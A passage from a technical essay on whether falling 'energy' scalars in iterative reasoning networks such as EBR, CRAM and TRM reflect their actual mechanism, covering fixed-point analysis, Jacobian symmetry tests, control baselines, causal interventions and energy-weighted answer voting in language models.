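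Gladstone and colleagues argue that putting the checker and the generator in one model prevents this kind of exploitation. Training through descent gives some support for this, because a wrong answer reached by lowering u adds to the loss and so changes the weights. EBR's selection results suggest that this works well on Sudoku, but the protection extends only to states like those in training.

The residual also loses some of its independence. In most networks it needs no labels, but EBR's training uses correct answers to decide which runs should settle. EBR's residual is therefore partly a halting score, and it can fail in the same way on unfamiliar tasks. On Sudoku-Extreme, stopping when the energy gradient was small gave a wrong answer in 0.21 percent of the runs that stopped, compared with 2.37 percent for TRM's halting score. On Maze-Unique, the gradient stayed at about ten times the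 threshold even when the route was correct, so this stopping rule could not be used.

CRAM never stopped at a wrong Sudoku board in over 1.2 million searches, although the same energy guides its search and decides when to stop. This worked because the energy had become an almost exact copy of the rules, so the search had nothing like u to exploit. For tasks whose rules nobody can write down, a separately trained energy that plays no part in the descent would be a more independent check, though two networks that learned from the same 1,000 puzzles could still share some mistakes.

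## Tests that could link a scalar to a mechanism

By design, EBR and CRAM compute by lowering an energy. For other networks, a paper that plots a falling scalar may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The scalar summarises the run | An exact formula, and traces from many runs |
| The scalar predicts the outcome | Comparisons between runs of the same puzzle, on new puzzles, against simpler predictors |
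| The network computes by lowering the scalar | A rule that derives each update from the scalar's slope, and experiments that change the state and confirm what the rule predicts |

### A speed function that helped to find a mechanism

One of the clearest successes with a scalar of this kind involved no claim that the network lowers it. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied trained recurrent networks whose state x follows dx/dt = F(x). They defined

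q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖²,

which is half the squared speed of the state and is zero exactly at fixed points. For a network that updates in steps, the counterpart of F is f(z; x) − z, so q is half the squared residual.

Sussillo and Barak minimised q with an ordinary optimisation program, which is different from running the network. In the toy map with a = 1.5, a run from 0.1 speeds up and ends at 0.707, while minimising q from 0.1 leads to the unstable fixed point at zero. Minimising q is useful because running a network forwards finds its attractors but almost never its saddles.

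Their main example is a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits. Each bit has an input that occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse. Minimising q from 600 states sampled from normal runs found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

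Sussillo and Barak found the explanation by linearising the network at these points, that is, approximating its motion nearby with its matrix of partial derivatives. A saddle with one unstable direction attracts states and then sends them one of two ways, here towards one stored memory or another. To check that the network uses the saddles to switch between memories, they varied the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle and finally crossed to the new memory.

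In another of their networks, a constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave. For each of 51 frequencies, the network has a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, far from any state it visits, so q would never reach zero along a run. Yet the linearised motion at the fixed point has two unstable directions with complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary part closely matches the output frequency.

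The most demanding check used a network that reports the average of its last two input pulses. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points (states where q is small), and always used the system from the nearest point. The linear systems stored the value of each new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 relative to the original network. The error was higher, at 0.074, for moving the previous value into the older slot. When Sussillo and Barak added noise to the original network's weights, q rose at all the slow points, but the network still did the task fairly well.

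These tasks are simple, and the method has limits on harder ones. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively, and notes that a linear approximation is valid only near a fixed point and cannot describe a region containing several.

### Whether the updates follow a slope

If a network computes by lowering E, its update should have the form

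f(z) = z − M∇E(z),

where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. M sets how far the state moves for a given slope in each direction, and mathematicians call this a choice of metric. In plain (Euclidean) gradient descent, M is just a step size times the identity.

When someone has proposed a particular E and M, the most direct test is to compute −M∇E and compare it with the actual step at many states. Otherwise, the Jacobian J of f can still rule such descriptions out. For plain gradient descent, J is the identity minus the step size times E's matrix of second derivatives, so it must be symmetric. *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation* (2026) states that a vector field is the gradient of some scalar if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric. The "if" direction requires a region without holes, which is why the scalar U for two oscillators worked on a line but not on a circle. A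 feedforward network fails the test because its early layers influence later ones but not the reverse. *Curl Descent* (2025) applies the same condition to learning rules and shows that networks mixing Hebbian changes, which strengthen connections between neurons that are active together, with their opposite cannot in general be descending any loss.

For a large network, automatic differentiation can multiply a random vector by J and by its transpose. If the two results differ, J is not symmetric.

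An update with an asymmetric J could still be gradient descent under another metric. Hopfield's voltages, the Energy Transformer and the attention model of Geshkovski and colleagues all lower an energy without following its plain gradient, and the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) derives a general guarantee for such systems from the convexity of certain functions. Eigenvalues provide a test that covers every metric M. At a fixed point the gradient of E is zero, so J = I − MH, where H is E's matrix of second derivatives. MH has the same eigenvalues as M^½HM^½, which are real because that matrix is symmetric. If J has complex eigenvalues at a fixed point, no smooth E and M can produce the update.

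Three linear updates with a fixed point at zero show the possibilities:

| Rows of J | Eigenvalues | Descent on an energy? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.6) | 0.5 and 0.7 | Yes, plain gradient descent |
| (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.1, 0.6) | 0.4 and 0.8 | Yes, in another metric |
| (0.6, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 ± 0.4i | No |

In the middle row, z₂ affects z₁ four times as strongly as z₁ affects z₂. Descending E = 0.05z₁² + 0.1z₁z₂ + 0.2z₂² with the z₁ step multiplied by four reproduces the update exactly. In the bottom row, the two influences have opposite signs, which no rescaling can fix. Each update there turns the state by 34 degrees and shortens it.

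Yet ‖z‖² falls by 48 percent at every update in the bottom row. Its plot would look like a perfect energy trace, but gradient descent on it would take the state straight to zero, without the rotation. A scalar can therefore be a proper Lyapunov function and still not account for the rotation in the network's updates.

The eigenvalue argument fails away from fixed points. Whenever a step goes even slightly downhill on E, some metric M at that state makes it the steepest step, so a claim that allows any metric adds little to the observation that E falls. A network that uses an energy can also have complex eigenvalues if it adds momentum or if one round chains steps on several energies. Each round of TRM applies layers many times, so a test on a whole round would not settle what each layer does. Shi and colleagues estimated the spectral radius at TRM's near-fixed states, which gives only the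 size of the largest eigenvalue. Standard methods such as Arnoldi iteration could also show whether that eigenvalue is complex.

The answer may also be a matter of degree. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) splits a trained network's weights into a part that descends an energy and a part that produces rotation. Splitting the weights into symmetric and antisymmetric matrices does not always give the low-dimensional motion an energy, so the paper modifies that split. Researchers can then run each part alone and see how much of the task it can still do.

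Plotting a scalar can sometimes be enough to refute a proposed mechanism. *Part 1*, a LessWrong post on token clusters in trained transformers, found the clusters that Geshkovski and colleagues predict. But the interaction energy fell at some point in every model and on every prompt tested. Under pure attraction between tokens it should only rise, so pure attraction does not explain the clusters. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a thesis on basins of attraction in generative models, concludes that the basin account "does not require an energy function to apply". Evidence that a network has attractors therefore still holds if the claim about its energy is dropped.

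### Baselines for a falling or informative scalar

If a run moves in a straight line to its end point, v·z falls at every update for half of all directions v. If the researcher can also choose the sign after seeing the data, every direction works except those perpendicular to the run. A fall in E on such runs is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism, unless E does better than scalars that nobody would take for one.

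Work on probes has dealt with a similar problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the network's states contain. Their control task gives inputs random labels, which a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents this as a standard baseline in interpretability.

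However, a control can be badly chosen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its probe learned 74 percent of these labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By the usual reading, this small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The control was flawed because a state that identifies a word already contains what the probe needs to look up that word's random label. A good control for a scalar should remove only the information being tested.

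For an iterative network, the number of completed updates is the most important variable to control for. In the example where accuracy rose from 10 percent after one update to 80 percent after 16, the update number alone would distinguish right states from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85 if equal numbers of states came from those two updates. Among states from the same update, its AUROC would be 0.5.

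*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would also work well for energies. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning recovers the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well partly by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must detect something besides position.

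Each of the following baselines for an energy trace removes a different explanation:

| Baseline | What to conclude if it does as well as E on the trained network |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with untrained weights | The architecture and input produce the pattern, and training is unnecessary |
| E computed with another puzzle's input | E does not measure how the state fits its own puzzle |
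| A puzzle with contradictory clues | A fall in E does not indicate progress towards a solution |
| A random quadratic form | The arrangement of the states matters, and the particular formula does not |
| The update number | E reflects elapsed time |

Two of these would directly test the bracket traces. The untrained-network test has a well-known precedent in image classification. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods for highlighting the pixels behind a classifier's decision give nearly the same picture after the network's weights are randomised. Those pictures looked convincing because they traced the edges in the image.

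Similar baselines can show where an improvement comes from. *Retrieval-Warmed Energy-Based Reasoning* (Sun, Harn and colleagues, 2026) adds a Hopfield memory to IRED, so that descent starts from a retrieved point. It compares matched retrievals with shuffled ones, random ones, the best single constant and an oracle. If a constant start helps as much as a matched one, the memory has only shifted the model towards common answers. Shuffled retrievals keep the variety of the starting points but break their connection to the problem.

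### Changing the state

Even a scalar that beats all these baselines may be a by-product of the computation. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the network's state and see what the network does next.

Return to the toy map with a = 1.5 and its energy V, and add a second number w that halves at every update and that the decoder ignores. The pair follows exact gradient descent on E = V(z) + w²/4, so it passes every test of gradient structure. Three pushes to a run that has settled at z = 0.707 and w = 0 give quite different results:

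| Push | Immediate effect on E | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| w to 2 | Rises by 1 | z stays at 0.707, and the answer never changes |
| z to 0.2 | Rises by 0.053 | z returns to 0.707, with the same answer |
| z to −0.707 | None | z stays there, with the other answer |

The push to w changes E without changing the answer, so part of E is unrelated to the answer. That part is also much larger than the rest, since the push raises E by 1, which is 16 times the full depth of V. The push to −0.707 changes the answer without changing E, because V is equally low at the right and wrong fixed points. Both results are consistent with the claim that the system descends E, which is true by construction. The evidence for that claim is that the slope of E correctly predicts the path after each push, including pushes to states that ordinary runs never visit.

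In a trained network, automatic differentiation can supply the directions. It can compute the gradients, with respect to the state, of E and of each cell's decoder margin (the score of the chosen digit minus that of the runner-up). Removing the component of E's gradient that lies in the span of the margin gradients leaves a direction that changes E but, for small steps, no margin. Removing the component of a margin's gradient that lies along E's gradient likewise leaves a direction that changes that margin while E stays constant. Such directions should be easy to find because a Sudoku has only 81 margins and the state has thousands of dimensions.

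In activation patching, the more familiar experiment of this type, researchers copy part of the internal state from one run into another and check whether the output changes to match the source. A patch can carry specific content, such as the type of an open bracket. Researchers cannot copy E alone, because many states have the same E and every patch also copies other properties. One remedy is to patch in several very different states that have the same E. If the network responds similarly to all of them, its response probably depends on E.

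Comparisons also need equally strong pushes in other directions. Random noise is a poor control if it never affects the answer, as in stuck TRM runs. A push may also move the network into states it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may be irrelevant. Goodfire, an interpretability company, addresses this by moving states along the curved surface they normally occupy. In Llama, the states for the seven days of the week lie on a ring, and a step along the ring shifts probability from one day to its neighbour.

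An intervention can change a model's output as predicted without confirming the proposed mechanism. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports that pushing the internal states of factual answers towards a region associated with false ones makes false answers more likely, and takes this as direct evidence of an attractor-like basin. The result is good causal evidence that the region affects the output, but a decoder that maps the region to false answers would produce the same result even if the region attracted nothing. If states pushed slightly out of the region returned to it, that would be evidence of a basin.

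Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, considers whether ordinary language models reason mainly in their hidden states, mainly in the text they write, or mainly through extra computation of any kind. Wang favours hidden states as the default view, but counts readouts from them only as "predictive diagnostics" until matched causal experiments succeed. The hidden-state signal must appear early, removing it must hurt performance more than a matched sham removal, and restoring it must help more than a random patch. A separate condition adds computation without any targeted change, to check whether extra computation alone explains the benefit.

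Wang's own results show why prediction is a poor guide to causal importance:

| | Early prediction (AUROC) | Accuracy change from removal, against sham | Accuracy change from patching, against sham | Advantage of keeping the hidden state over keeping the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.70 | −8.6 | +6.3 | +4.9 |
| Questions where a written plan controls retrieval | 0.66 | −5.0 | +2.7 | −1.9 |

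The readouts predict almost equally well in the two settings, but removing the signal does much more damage in maths, and the last column changes sign. No one could tell from the predictions alone that the written text matters more in the retrieval task. On harder maths problems where search helps, adding computation beat both kinds of targeted change by at least 3.4 points when total compute was matched. The corresponding control for a recursive reasoner is a run with the same number of extra updates and no push.

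Wang's experiments concern multidimensional parts of the hidden state, so they do not show that any single number is causal. The rule still applies to energies. By that rule, E in AKOrN is a good predictor on Sudoku, but its role in the mechanism has not been tested with targeted pushes.

### An energy computed from sampled answers

The word "energy" is now common in work on language models that have no loop at all. Awadhiya (2026), in *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics*, describes correct chains of reasoning as deep, wide attractor basins and hallucinations as sharp, unstable minima. The method samples several written solutions from Microsoft's Phi-3.5, assigns each an energy E called the spectral entropy of its trajectory, and weights it by

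P ∝ e^(−βE).

Accuracy on GSM8K rises from 84.7 to 90.1 percent. Awadhiya takes this as evidence that inference is better modelled as settling into a basin than as greedy next-token prediction.

The basins in this account belong to the model's output distribution. The model generates each solution token by token, and the weighting only favours some finished solutions over others. No step updates a latent state to lower E. The exponential form does not add an energy landscape, because any positive weight W can be written as e^(−βE) with E = −(log W)/β.

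With β = 0, the method is a plain majority vote. Suppose three solutions give answer A, each with energy 2, and two give answer B, each with energy 1. The majority vote picks A, and the weighted vote does too until β exceeds 0.41, when it switches to B. Only the improvement over the majority vote can be attributed to the energy, and the two reported accuracies do not isolate that improvement.

The majority vote alone could account for much of the improvement Awadhiya reports. In *ARBITER* (2026), a majority vote over 24 samples raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.7 to 91.8 percent without using energy. Llama and Phi are different models, so Llama's gain cannot be subtracted from Phi's, but Llama started from the same accuracy and gained more. Awadhiya's improvement is therefore not evidence for attractors until someone runs the comparison at β = 0. Evidence for basins would also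 require disturbing a partly written solution and checking whether the model returns to the same line of reasoning.

Other papers use "energy" for different quantities. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* computes energies from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and finds that discrepancies between them correlate with factual errors. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses "reasoning energy" for a measure of how much a model transforms its internal states at each reasoning step. With Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, that energy is lowest at the last step, and lower still when the last step is wrong, so low energy does not indicate a good state in this case.

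### Uses that need no mechanism

Engineers can reasonably argue that they don't need to know the mechanism, because a residual that stops a run at the right time saves the same amount of computation whether or not the network computes by lowering it. *Solve the Loop* describes a model that solves for a fixed point and uses convergence to determine the number of iterations. *EDIS* (2026) tracks how a language model's uncertainty changes as it writes, and reports an 82 percent relative improvement in accuracy from selecting answers this way. It uses uncertainty as a diagnostic signal without requiring an energy landscape. Requiring true descent may even reduce accuracy, since the settings that make *NRGPT* follow a gradient are not necessarily the ones that work best.

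This reply is right about stopping and debugging, as long as the user tests the scalar for its intended use. For a stopping rule, that means measuring, on new problems, how much computation it saves and how many right answers it loses. For debugging, the scalar often only needs to change when something breaks, as the spectral radius of one learned matrix did in the failed training runs of *Parcae*.

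The reply is weaker when someone relies on the scalar outside the conditions of the test. A residual threshold tuned on Sudoku fails on runs like the correct Light-Up one, and no one could predict that failure from the Sudoku data. Using the scalar to steer a network is riskier still. In the toy example, changing w to lower E would improve every reading on the monitor but leave a wrong answer unchanged.
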